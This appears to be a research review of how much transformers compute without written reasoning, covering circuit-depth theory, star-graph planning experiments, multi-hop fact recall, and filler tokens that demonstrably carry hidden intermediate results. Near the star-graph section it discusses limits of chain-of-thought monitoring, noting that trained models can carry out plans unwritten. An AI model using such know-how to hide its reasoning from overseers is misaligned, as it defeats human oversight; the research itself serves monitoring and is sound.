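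*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. To solve problems outside TC⁰ without writing anything down, it has to repeat some of its layers more often as the input gets longer. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that the result holds for several types of attention and network widths, with AC⁰ in place of TC⁰ when precision is fixed.

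These theorems suggest why swapped traces might help in mazes but not with long arithmetic problems. If the tokens carry no information about the current problem, they should act much like filler, which gives the model room for parallel computation but no extra serial depth.

### Opaque serial depth

Models are awkward to compare by number of layers because designers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose measuring opaque serial depth instead, which is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through anything interpretable, such as a written token. Each operation can combine at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two steps, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two totals. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps.

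A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a total depth of $2 + 4 + 3 = 9$ steps. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second multiplies its four inputs by weights in one step, adds the products in two, and applies the function in one. The output unit multiplies in one step and adds in two.

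For Google's Gemma 3 models, the estimated circuit depth at the longest text each model accepts ranges from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the largest figure. These estimates are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function. They also include elementary arithmetic, so a depth of 11,662 doesn't mean the model can carry out 11,662 steps of reasoning.

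Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an automatic method to estimate a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They conclude that mixing experts probably lowers depth. But the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, and they calculated its depth for a text of 512 tokens, so the experts may not be the main reason for its lower depth.

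Coconut's continuous thoughts and internalisation both reduce how much a model writes, but they affect its opaque serial depth differently. If continuous thoughts don't count as interpretable, 100 of them multiply the depth by about 100. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) that internalisation leaves the depth unchanged, because it only trains the existing layers to do more in each pass.

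Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Redwood Research, also propose a more specific rule for what counts as interpretable. Tokens qualify if the model first learned them from human-readable material and nobody has since turned them into a code for some other kind of data. They still qualify if later training makes the text hard for people to follow. By their measure, no open-source model that reasons in writing has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers have enabled longer chains of computation mostly by having models write more.

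The choice of what counts as readable can affect a model's calculated depth more than anything else. DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text and revises it over several rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts count as readable, but could be about 48 times as large in the worst case if they don't. Even a low depth only limits what a model can compute between tokens, and doesn't guarantee that the tokens describe what the model did.

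### From possible solutions to trained models

For Kolaitis and Sengupta, a central challenge is to connect these theorems with the behaviour of trained models. One difficulty is that the theorems concern the worst case. A problem lies outside TC⁰ if no suitable circuits can solve every instance, but a model might still solve nearly all the instances it is given. Typical instances can be much easier than the worst ones, as with iGSM problems that multiply by zero.

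Training may not find suitable weights even when a theorem proves that they exist. Pfau and colleagues cite a rough capacity estimate that a transformer with 10 million parameters could solve 3SUM for up to 10,000 inputs. Their own model was more than three times as large, yet without filler dots it failed on only a dozen inputs. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports that transformers learn a general method for finding connections only when they are trained on the right data.

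In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) study a task related to planning, in which a model checks whether a given plan works. Suppose each action either puts a ball of some colour in a bag or removes all balls of that colour, and the model must say whether the bag contains a red ball at the end. If the rules forbid adding a colour that is already there or removing one that isn't, the model can answer by comparing the number of red additions and removals. They prove that, under a formal model of training, transformers can learn this kind of check from short plans and apply it to longer ones.

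Without those rules, counting additions and removals gives the wrong answer, because two additions followed by one removal leave no red balls. The model has to find the last action that involved red. An idealised transformer of fixed depth can do this for plans of any length. But the theory predicts that models trained on short plans won't learn a method that works on long ones, and earlier experiments on an equivalent task found this failure.

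## Can a model learn to look ahead from final answers alone?

A network with the right weights can follow a short chain of steps in a single forward pass, but training has to find those weights, and a final answer provides little information about the steps that lead to it. Researchers have studied this problem mainly on star graphs, a planning task small enough that success depends on one choice.

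### The star-graph task

A star graph has a start node at its centre and several branches of equal length. The target is the end of one branch, and the model must find the first node on the way there. In this example the start is 5 and the target is 8:

```
      2 --- 9 --- 4
     /
    5 --- 7 --- 1 --- 8
     \
      3 --- 6 --- 0
```

The model doesn't see the drawing. It receives the links in random order, followed by the start and the target:

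```
6 0 | 5 7 | 9 4 | 1 8 | 3 6 | 5 2 | 7 1 | 2 9 | 5 3 | start 5 | target 8
```

The answer is 7, but the model can't tell this from the links near the start. Nodes 2, 7 and 3 each have one link to the start and one link outwards, the branches are equally long, and the labels are random. The model has to trace 8 back to 1 and 1 back to 7, or follow the branches outwards until one of them reaches 8. Each link between the start and the target counts as one lookahead step, so this graph has three.

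A model that has learned only to pick a neighbour of the start will be right a third of the time. Learning part of the correct method does not improve on this, because a model that traces the path from 8 back to 1 but no further still has to guess. In an open maze, by contrast, heading towards the goal often works. Scores on star graphs have to come from single attempts, since 64 guesses among three branches would almost certainly include the right one.

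### The Clever Hans shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced the task to show that ordinary training can fail to teach planning. They asked the model for the whole path, which in the example is 5, 7, 1, 8. They trained their models by teacher forcing, the standard method in which the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it.

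Teacher forcing makes most of the path trivial to predict. When the model predicts 1, it has already seen 7, so it only has to find the link that leads on from 7. It can find 8 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned this shortcut, predicting the later nodes no longer trains it to trace the path back from the target. Only the first move still requires lookahead, so the model has to learn the entire method from that one token.

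One argument is that learning to look ahead from final answers alone is extremely hard. Suppose the network could perform any of 10 operations at each of four steps. That makes $10^4 = 10{,}000$ possible procedures, and the number grows exponentially with the number of steps. If only one procedure gives the right first move, the training signal doesn't indicate which of the others are nearly right.

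Their experiments fit this account. They trained several models on 200,000 graphs each, including a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The models learned the training examples perfectly but did no better than guessing on new graphs of the same shape. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first move, most models followed that branch to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the target. These models had therefore learned to follow links but not to choose a branch.

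A star-graph model goes wrong on its first move, before errors can accumulate, so its failure differs from the compounding errors that Gandhi and colleagues hoped to fix with backtracking.

Two changes to the training helped. In one, the model wrote the path backwards, as 8, 1, 7, 5. Even small models trained from scratch could then learn the task, because each token required only one lookup. The reversed path therefore works as a trace. The other change, "teacherless" training, removed the shortcut by replacing the correct path in the input with placeholder tokens. Most models then couldn't fit even the training data, but models did learn to plan on some of the easier graphs. In one of these cases, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes near the target before those near the start, as we would expect if it was working backwards. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*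 (2024) also notes that the teacherless method worked inconsistently.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the problem also affects richer tasks, such as writing a story whose ending depends on an earlier plan, but they didn't test this. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the star graph as a textbook adversarial case for next-token learning.

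### Training on mixed depths

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) got a very different result. They trained a tiny six-layer transformer to name the next node on a path through graphs with one-way links. The model answered immediately, and after 883 million training examples it was almost always right, even on problems that needed many lookahead steps.

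The choice of training graphs was crucial. Random graphs seldom need more than one or two steps of lookahead, and a model trained on them did badly on deeper problems. So the researchers built a "balanced" set in which every depth up to 20 was equally common and the answer couldn't be guessed from simple clues. A model trained on depths up to 12 also worked at depths 13 and 14, but no deeper.

To find out how the model searched, they altered its attention to one position at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. They concluded that it merges paths. For each node, the network stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it. Take a chain of one-way links from A through B, C and D to E:

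| Stage | What B can reach | What C can reach | What D can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | C | D | E |
| After one merge | C, D | D, E | E |
| After two merges | C, D, E | D, E | E |

At each merge, a node adds to its own set the set stored at a node it can already reach. After two merges, the network has found that B leads to E, so B is the right move from A. The sets can double in size at every layer, as in the theoretical constructions for following a chain. The trained network didn't always make the largest merge available, which helps explain why it failed at depths well beyond those in its training.

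However, with the network fixed at eight layers, fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs got larger. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks showed no clear advantage. Letting the model write out a depth-first search made the task easier, but the model still struggled on larger graphs.

The model also had an advantage over standard language models, because every position in its input could use information from every other position. In a standard model, a link near the beginning of the list can't use information from a link near the end. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) found that this restriction accounts for part of the difficulty. Standard models could learn small star graphs when the links of each branch appeared in order, even if the branches were interleaved.

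Frydenlund then kept the random order and tried other changes, several of which made small star graphs learnable. One let any node on a branch be the target during training. In the example, the target might be 1 instead of 8, which leaves only two steps. Training on branches of different lengths also worked. Both changes left the Clever Hans shortcut available, so the shortcut can't fully explain the original failure.

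Frydenlund argues that the successful changes all break the task into smaller versions of itself. Once a model has traced 8 back to 1, the rest of the problem is the same as if the target had been 1 from the start. A model that has learned the two-step problem therefore needs only one more lookup to solve the three-step one. Training on mixed depths in effect supplies intermediate steps, even though every example contains only a problem and its answer. None of Frydenlund's methods worked reliably as the branches became longer or more numerous.

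Some written traces didn't help. In one experiment, the model had to list the first and last node of every branch, in sorted order, before answering. Only 4 of 80 training runs learned the task. The models could often identify the first node of a branch but couldn't match it with the last, although matching them requires no choice between plans. Frydenlund concludes that the main difficulty is following a chain of links internally. If the trace records only the two ends of the chain, the model must still follow the links between them in a single forward pass.

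### The Depth Ceiling

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how deep a model can learn to plan without training on easier problems. They trained each model on star graphs of a single depth and asked only for the first move. This removed the Clever Hans shortcut, because there were no later nodes to predict. But the model still faced the problem Bachmann and Nagarajan had described, since it had to learn the whole method from one token per example.

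The researchers started at three lookahead steps because, with two, a model could simply name the node next to the target. If a model succeeded at one depth, they restored its original weights and trained it on the next depth.

Accuracy isn't comparable between graphs with different numbers of branches, so they converted it to a skill score. For $k$ branches,

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

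A skill score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches but 0.67 with ten. The tests used graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. A model counted as able to plan at a given depth if, for at least one of these branch counts, guessing would do as well no more than once in 100,000 tests.

| Model | Training graphs of each kind | Greatest depth learned |
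|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None (three examples in the prompt) | 7 |

Qwen3-32B has about 20,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer but learned to look ahead only two more steps. Size helped more with handling many branches. The small transformer failed on graphs with ten branches even at three steps, while Qwen2.5-7B solved those graphs perfectly.

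The small model's success at three steps conflicts less with the complete failure reported earlier than Xu and colleagues suggest. Bachmann and Nagarajan's detailed tests of the first move used branches with four steps, and the small model also failed at that length. Frydenlund's baseline model failed at four steps too, even with only two branches and 100 million fresh training examples, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the small model's failure there.

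A shortage of layers does not explain the failure either. Xu and colleagues increased the small network from 8 layers to 32, and separately made it wider and gave it more attention heads, but no version learned the four-step task. The training curves suggest a different problem. The models first learned to name a neighbour of the start, which brought accuracy up to chance. Some then jumped to near-perfect accuracy, while the others stayed at chance and memorised the training graphs.

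The exact limits for the large models are less certain, partly because larger models were trained on less data. GPT-4o was trained on only 100 graphs of each kind because of the cost. Xu and colleagues report that more data didn't overcome the limits of the open models, but they couldn't check this for GPT-4o.

The pattern of successes at five steps is also odd. Qwen3-32B solved graphs with four and five branches but failed with two, three and ten. GPT-4o solved graphs with two, three, five and ten branches but failed with four. Training seems to find the method sometimes and miss it at other times. If five steps were instead at the edge of what these networks could compute, we would expect failures to begin as the number of branches grew. Repeated training runs might therefore extend the observed limits somewhat.

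GPT-5.4's result is not directly comparable with the others because nobody outside OpenAI can fine-tune the model. Xu and colleagues instead put three solved examples in the prompt and turned off written reasoning. The model's skill at six steps ranged from 0.36 to 0.76, depending on the number of branches, which is well above chance but far from reliable. At eight steps, it did no better than guessing.

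Without examples, they put the model's limit at five steps, which is probably too low. At six steps, the model scored above chance with every number of branches, though never by enough to meet their strict threshold. Across the five tests combined, its skill scores correspond to about 208 correct answers out of 500, while guessing would give about 138.

### Discovering a method and carrying it out

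A model that fails at six steps might be unable to carry out six steps internally, or it might be able to but never find the method during training. Xu and colleagues' other experiments help distinguish these explanations.

They took models trained at the greatest depth they had mastered and tested them on deeper graphs. Models trained on five-step graphs still did better than chance at eight steps, whereas training directly on six, seven or eight steps produced only guessing. Qwen3-32B, for example, could apply a method to eight-step graphs that it couldn't have learned from them. (Xu and colleagues give eight steps as the overall limit, although they also describe GPT-4o as above chance four steps beyond its training depth, which would be nine.)

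Models that had learned the method also had trouble carrying it out on deeper graphs. They often chose a later node on the right branch instead of the first one, which in the example would mean answering 1 instead of 7. Such errors made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes, which suggests that it was tracing back from the target but stopping too soon. Models that had never learned the method didn't make this kind of error.

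The task became much easier when Xu and colleagues trained models to write the nodes from the target back to the first move, such as "8 1 7". The Qwen models learned within about 20 training updates and solved graphs with 20 lookahead steps almost perfectly. The small transformer also solved most of the 20-step graphs, though not those with ten branches. Tracing back from the target takes one lookup per token, with no choices. This may explain why Saparov and colleagues found that written search didn't solve the problem of large graphs, since a depth-first search has to keep track of which nodes it has visited and where to return after a dead end.

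The clearest comparison uses only the small transformer. Xu and colleagues taught it to write the backward path, then used internalisation to remove the written nodes one at a time. With two branches, it learned to answer six-step graphs perfectly without writing any intermediate nodes, twice the depth it had reached from answers alone. The network could therefore carry out a six-step method that it hadn't discovered through outcome supervision. It failed at seven steps, and with three or more branches it still managed only three steps.

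Two-branch graphs may also allow an easier method, in which the network follows one branch and chooses the other if the first doesn't reach the target. But this method was also available when the model trained on answers alone, and the model still didn't get past three steps.

### What supervised steps add

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) provide a theory of this difference in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. They prove that a simple recurrent network can learn any computation that takes a polynomial number of steps if it is trained on enough of the intermediate results. The number of examples and training updates needed is also polynomial.

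The proof breaks the computation into a circuit of small gates. Each gate depends on only a few earlier results, so each is easy to learn separately. At test time, the network has to use its own results instead of the correct ones, but the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates at the individual steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1% at each, that is at most 10%.

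Without intermediate results, some of these computations are practically impossible to learn. If standard cryptography is secure, some functions are easy to compute, but no efficient learner trained only on inputs and answers can predict their outputs much better than random guessing. This limit applies to every efficient training method, including teacher forcing.

Wies and colleagues also trained a transformer on the hidden-parity problem, which Tsilivis and colleagues later used to study internalisation. On 32-bit strings, the model had learned nothing from answers alone after more than 2 million updates. It learned easily when training included the parities of small groups of bits, which it then combined into the parities of larger groups.

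Frydenlund notes that an earlier construction turns parity into a star-graph problem in which the model gives only the first move. The general star-graph task is therefore at least as hard as parity, which makes the failures less surprising. The theorem shows that some tasks need intermediate supervision, but it doesn't predict a limit at three steps or at seven. Wies and colleagues say it is still unclear which tasks need this supervision. They also leave open how much is enough, since the model in their proof receives the result of every step.

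### Chains of memorised facts

In star graphs, all the links are in the prompt. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) instead studied chains of facts that a model has to memorise. Their training text described 500 invented people and 20 kinds of relationship in sentences such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". It also included questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", each with its answer but without the names of the people in between.

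A small GPT-2 model trained from scratch learned to answer new questions that chained two, three or four facts. The amount of training it needed rose steeply:

| Facts in the chain | Training questions that were enough | All possible questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| 4 | 2 million | 16 million |

With half as many four-fact questions, accuracy was only 6.3%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Three lengths are too few to establish a trend, but a further experiment supports their explanation. When they allowed only one kind of relationship in each of the first two places of a four-fact question, 20,000 questions were enough. The amount of data needed therefore depended mainly on the number of possible combinations of relationships, which multiplies by 20 with each extra fact. The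 model didn't have to see most of those combinations, since 2 million questions are only an eighth of the possible total.

The intermediate people appeared in order across the network's layers. Replacing information about the first person in the chain affected the answer mainly in the first layer. For the second person, the effect was in the second and third layers, and for later people it was in higher layers. This is good evidence that the model worked through the chain and didn't just match questions to answers.

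Yao and colleagues also report that the number of layers a model needs grows linearly with the number of facts, and support this with a theorem. For a chain of $k$ facts, it gives

$$L \geq \frac{k}{8pdH},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $p$ the number of bits in each internal number, $d$ the network's width and $H$ the number of attention heads. The theorem assumes that the starting person doesn't affect where the network directs its attention. The bound is very weak in practice. A network with GPT-2 Small's width of 768 and 12 attention heads, using 16-bit numbers, would need a second layer only for chains of more than a million facts. The linear growth that matters for real models is the observed habit of looking up one fact after another, and the theorem doesn't rule out a shallower method.

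When the model learned two-fact questions first, then three-fact and finally four-fact ones, it needed only 100,000 four-fact questions instead of 2 million. Mixing all the questions together from the start, with the same total amount of training, brought only modest gains.

Saparov and colleagues didn't need to present easy problems first, which complicates the case for mixed depths. The tasks may differ in how much learning one step helps with the next. Each step in the graph task repeats the same kind of lookup in the prompt. In Yao's task, the network has to retrieve different memorised facts at different layers, so learning to look up the first fact may help less with looking up the fourth.

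### Training direct answers alongside derivations

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) combined a direct answer and a written derivation in the same training example. Its problems consist of facts and if-then rules. For instance, the model is told that A and B are true, that A and B together imply C, and that C implies D. It must then say whether D follows, which takes two rounds of deduction.

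With the "corrective objective", each training example contains the problem, the direct answer and the derivation. The network has no access to the derivation while producing the answer, or to the answer while producing the derivation, so it has to work out each from the problem. Both tasks use the same weights, so what the network learns from the derivation can improve its direct answers. At test time it can answer without writing any steps.

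In networks with eight layers, the corrective objective raised the accuracy of direct answers by an average of 18.9 percentage points on problems no larger or deeper than those in training, but barely raised it on problems that were both larger and deeper. The test problems came from a different generator than the training problems, so the gain didn't depend on familiar patterns in the training set. Adding layers raised accuracy further, and by 128 layers, direct answers were about as accurate as written derivations on problems with up to six rounds of deduction. Written derivations were still more accurate on deeper problems.

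Vompa and Tammet also tried to remove misleading clues, such as a link between the number of rules and the right answer, by editing problems into nearly identical pairs with opposite answers. On problems of familiar size and depth, this improved direct answers by about 7 points when the model also trained on derivations, but brought no measurable gain when it didn't. They suggest that a model relying entirely on such clues has nothing useful left to learn from once the clues are gone. Star graphs put a model in a similar position because they offer no such clues.

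These results show, more strongly than the internalisation of star graphs, that a model can learn to carry out several steps internally if its training includes those steps in writing. They don't show that final answers are enough, because the derivations provide step supervision. The results come from small networks and artificial logic, with labels that mark each part of a rule for the model.

### How well star graphs represent planning

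Xu and colleagues describe star graphs as a lower bound on difficulty, since the task is simple and a model that fails at it might be expected to fail at harder ones. That is reasonable if difficulty means the amount of computation, but the task may be unusually hard to learn because training gives no credit for a partly correct method. Xu and colleagues accept that theorem proving and programming often provide more intermediate clues. Frydenlund goes further, arguing that the task is hard to learn because of its minimal design, and warns against using graph search as a stand-in for other kinds of search.

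Natural text also mixes short and long chains of reasoning, whereas Xu and colleagues deliberately trained on one depth at a time. A model trained on millions of one-step and two-step inferences might learn a method that extends to longer chains. Yao's results suggest that an unordered mixture may not help much, but those of Saparov and Frydenlund suggest that such a mixture can help.

The pretrained models provide some evidence, since they had already read a vast amount of mixed text before Xu and colleagues tested them. GPT-4o had learned enough from that text to plan four steps ahead on star graphs without examples or fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 managed five or six. Both did better than the small transformer, which managed three, but neither reached the depth of 20 that Saparov's tiny model achieved with a carefully balanced training set. The GPT models' scores may underestimate what they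 can do with more familiar material, because lists of randomly numbered links are rare in ordinary text.

The limit for the newest models is harder to establish. Fine-tuning did at least as well as examples in the prompt in every model that Xu and colleagues could fine-tune, so seven steps is better read as a minimum for GPT-5.4 than as a maximum. They tested a version from March 2026, and later models may manage more steps.

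All these limits apply to answers without written steps. Xu and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning because it usually lets a model write before answering, which would have defeated the purpose of their test. Their results don't conflict with DeepSeek's success with R1-Zero, which wrote out its reasoning first.

Xu and colleagues see their findings as encouraging for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read a model's reasoning to detect harmful plans, because models that can't discover deep plans internally would have to write them down. But the same study found that after training on written steps, a small model could learn to carry out a deeper plan without writing it down, and Vompa and Tammet achieved something similar with logical deduction. Whether monitoring can detect such plans therefore depends on how developers train their models as well as on what models can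 discover unaided.

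## How much large pretrained models work out without writing

Filler tokens, such as dots or counting, are a simple way to test what a pretrained model can do internally, because the model can't use them to write down results. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that filler didn't help a large model, and Pfau and colleagues' small network learned to use it only with the help of written traces. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes another early attempt, in which models benefited from special "pause" tokens if they had seen them throughout pretraining, but introducing the tokens only in fine-tuning gave mixed results. Several recent pretrained models have learned to use filler by themselves, although there was little reason to expect this, since ordinary text contains neither pause tokens nor traces of the kind Pfau used.

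### Chains of remembered facts

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested models on chains of facts they already knew. One question asks for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. The model has to recall 37, then Nebraska, then the goldenrod, and may write only the last. Greenblatt chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and avoided steps so familiar that a model could skip them.

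The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300:

| Model | Two facts, no filler | Two facts, filler | Three facts, no filler | Three facts, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 9.7% with two facts and 3.9% with three. With four facts, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer for it and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, but acknowledges a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the software reporting it.

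Greenblatt had earlier seen a smaller effect in competition mathematics. On 907 mostly easy problems, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% when it had to answer immediately and 51% after the same counting filler. Dots and dummy Latin worked about as well as numbers, and so did repeating the problem several times. In the original prompt, Greenblatt told the model that the extra tokens would give it space to process the problem. The result was much the same when Greenblatt instead called them distractors that gave it space to forget the problem, which suggests that the filler didn't help merely by changing how the model interpreted the prompt.

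Filler adds no serial depth, so it should help most with work that a network can do in parallel. Greenblatt's other tests show how much it matters whether steps can run in parallel. When asked to add two recalled numbers, such as the age at which someone died and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89.0% of the time and Opus 4.5 85.7%. A network can look up both numbers at once. When the question instead asked for the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, accuracy fell to 36.0% and 7.3%. The extra step is simple, but it can't begin until the addition is finished.

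Recall seems to be an obstacle as well as chain length. Greenblatt also put a table of all the possible facts for each step into the prompt, so that the model only had to match entries instead of remembering facts. With the problem and tables repeated, Opus 4.5 followed two or three links perfectly and four links more than 75% of the time. Retrieving a memorised fact from a value that exists only inside the network seems harder than finding the same fact in the prompt. In the small GPT-2 that Yao and colleagues studied, successive facts appeared in successive layers, so a fact might be unusable if it is stored in an earlier layer than the one that produces the value needed to look it up.

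Whether a model can combine facts without writing also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, which rules out remembered answers and other shortcuts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing, but could succeed if one fact was invented and the other came from pretraining. A model that can chain facts about famous people and chemical elements may therefore be unable to chain two facts it learned through fine-tuning.

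### Computation behind the dots

A higher score with filler doesn't reveal what happens at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues looked inside two models with downloadable weights: DeepSeek V3, whose base version was the starting point for R1-Zero, and Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Neither had been trained with reinforcement learning on written reasoning. The researchers gave each model five solved examples containing filler, then a new question followed by filler and the word "Answer".

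| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts added | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

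The equations gave by far the largest gains. They need no outside knowledge, but every quantity depends on the one before:

$$51 \;\to\; 2 \times 51 = 102 \;\to\; 102 - 21 = 81 \;\to\; 3 \times 81 = 243 \;\to\; 243 - 79 = 164.$$

DeepSeek V3 got nearly a third of these four-operation problems right without filler, and filler doubled its accuracy. This suggests that the network already had enough layers for four operations but often made mistakes when it had to do everything at a handful of positions. That explanation is more likely than filler lengthening the serial computation.

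The filler helped when it came after the question but not before it, where the network doesn't yet have the question to work on. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled numbers or letters did about 10 points worse on the Mozart type of question. As the filler grew very long, it stopped helping and eventually hurt. The effect also isn't universal among large models. Qwen 3, with 480 billion parameters, gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

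Brauer and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5, a later version trained to reason in writing, with its usual trace suppressed. Adding filler raised its score on the equations from 31% to 46%. In another test, they told the model not to reason in words and let it write the filler itself. It did so in 71% of attempts, and in those its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 numbers. A model can therefore improve its accuracy by writing a trace that contains no information about the problem.

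Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the positions held. The network's last step normally turns only the top layer's numbers into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies that step to the numbers at any layer and position, showing which token would be most probable if the network stopped there.

For tungsten plus carbon, that would mean looking for 74, 6 and 80. Across many such questions, the first fact appeared mostly in the earliest filler tokens and the second somewhat later. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got a question wrong, both facts were usually still there but the sum was missing, so it had failed to combine them. This helps explain why filler added only three points to its score on this task. The dots gave the model somewhere to put the facts, but its main problem was combining them.

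Adding filler also changed the model's attention. Without filler, the answer position at one middle layer directed up to 15.8% of its attention to the question. With 100 filler tokens, 3–4% went to the question and 18% went to the filler tokens, which themselves attended to the question.

The logit lens also shows that computing over filler dots differs from reasoning in writing. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for the equations, each value appeared inside the network just before the position where the model wrote it. With 25 dots, the values appeared in layer order, as they did when it answered with no filler, but were spread over the dots. The process resembled one ordinary forward pass with extra positions to compute in, as we would expect from the circuit theorems.

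### Transplanting the filler

A network can contain a value that has no effect on its answer. To test for an effect, Brauer and colleagues transferred the contents of the filler positions from one problem to another. For example, the target question could ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), and the donor question for Schubert's age at death plus 93 (124). The researchers ran the model on both questions and saved the internal numbers that later positions read from the donor's dots. They then substituted these for the numbers at the target's dots, leaving the target's question unchanged. If the dots carry the composer's age, the model's answer should move towards 124.

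They did this for 500 pairs of questions with 100 dots each. The donor's answer typically rose from 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and in 13% of cases the model gave it as its answer. On 409 pairs of equation problems, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th. The transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7% of these cases, but the new answer was the donor's in only 6.4%. In most of the other cases where the answer changed, the transplant disrupted the model's calculation without replacing it with the donor's.

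A full swap is a demanding standard because the target's own question is still in the prompt, and the answer position can still attend to it. The jump in rank is better evidence, since there is no reason random damage would favour one particular wrong number over hundreds of others. For addition, transplanting only the positions where a fact could be decoded produced most of the effect, while transplanting the remaining positions produced almost none.

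This goes further than the swapped-trace experiments on mazes, which left open whether the model used the irrelevant trace when it answered. In DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, tokens that mean nothing to a reader demonstrably hold intermediate results that the answer depends on. We don't know whether small maze models use swapped traces in the same way, because nobody has run the transplant on them.

Brauer and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance. They applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position, subtracted the average over many questions to remove what the questions had in common, and added up the scores. The right value was among the top two tokens in 35–85% of cases, depending on the model and task. When another language model picked from the top 50, it was right 82–94% of the time. That second model might have solved the problem itself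 and picked values from its own solution, but it lost its advantage when the researchers removed the true values from the list. The tasks were easy to decode in one respect, because each intermediate value was a number or a name that fits in a token or two, and a half-formed plan might not fit.

### Longer problems

Arithmetic on four quantities is still a small problem. To compare models on larger problems, researchers estimate how long each would take a person, then find the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* estimates it for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on 37 benchmarks with no written reasoning. The older GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes on nearly the same tests.

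GPT-6 Astra proved hard to measure because it was at least 98% accurate on ten of the benchmarks. The method assumes that success falls smoothly as problems get longer. After correction for guessing, the fitted curve for a problem of length $t$ has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{a}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $a$ controls how steeply success falls. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, $h$ came out at 2.5 hours and $a$ at only 0.28. By this curve, the model succeeds 80% of the time on one-minute problems and still 50% of the time on problems 150 times as long. A line that flat can't locate a limit, and the margin of error ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest problem in the set.

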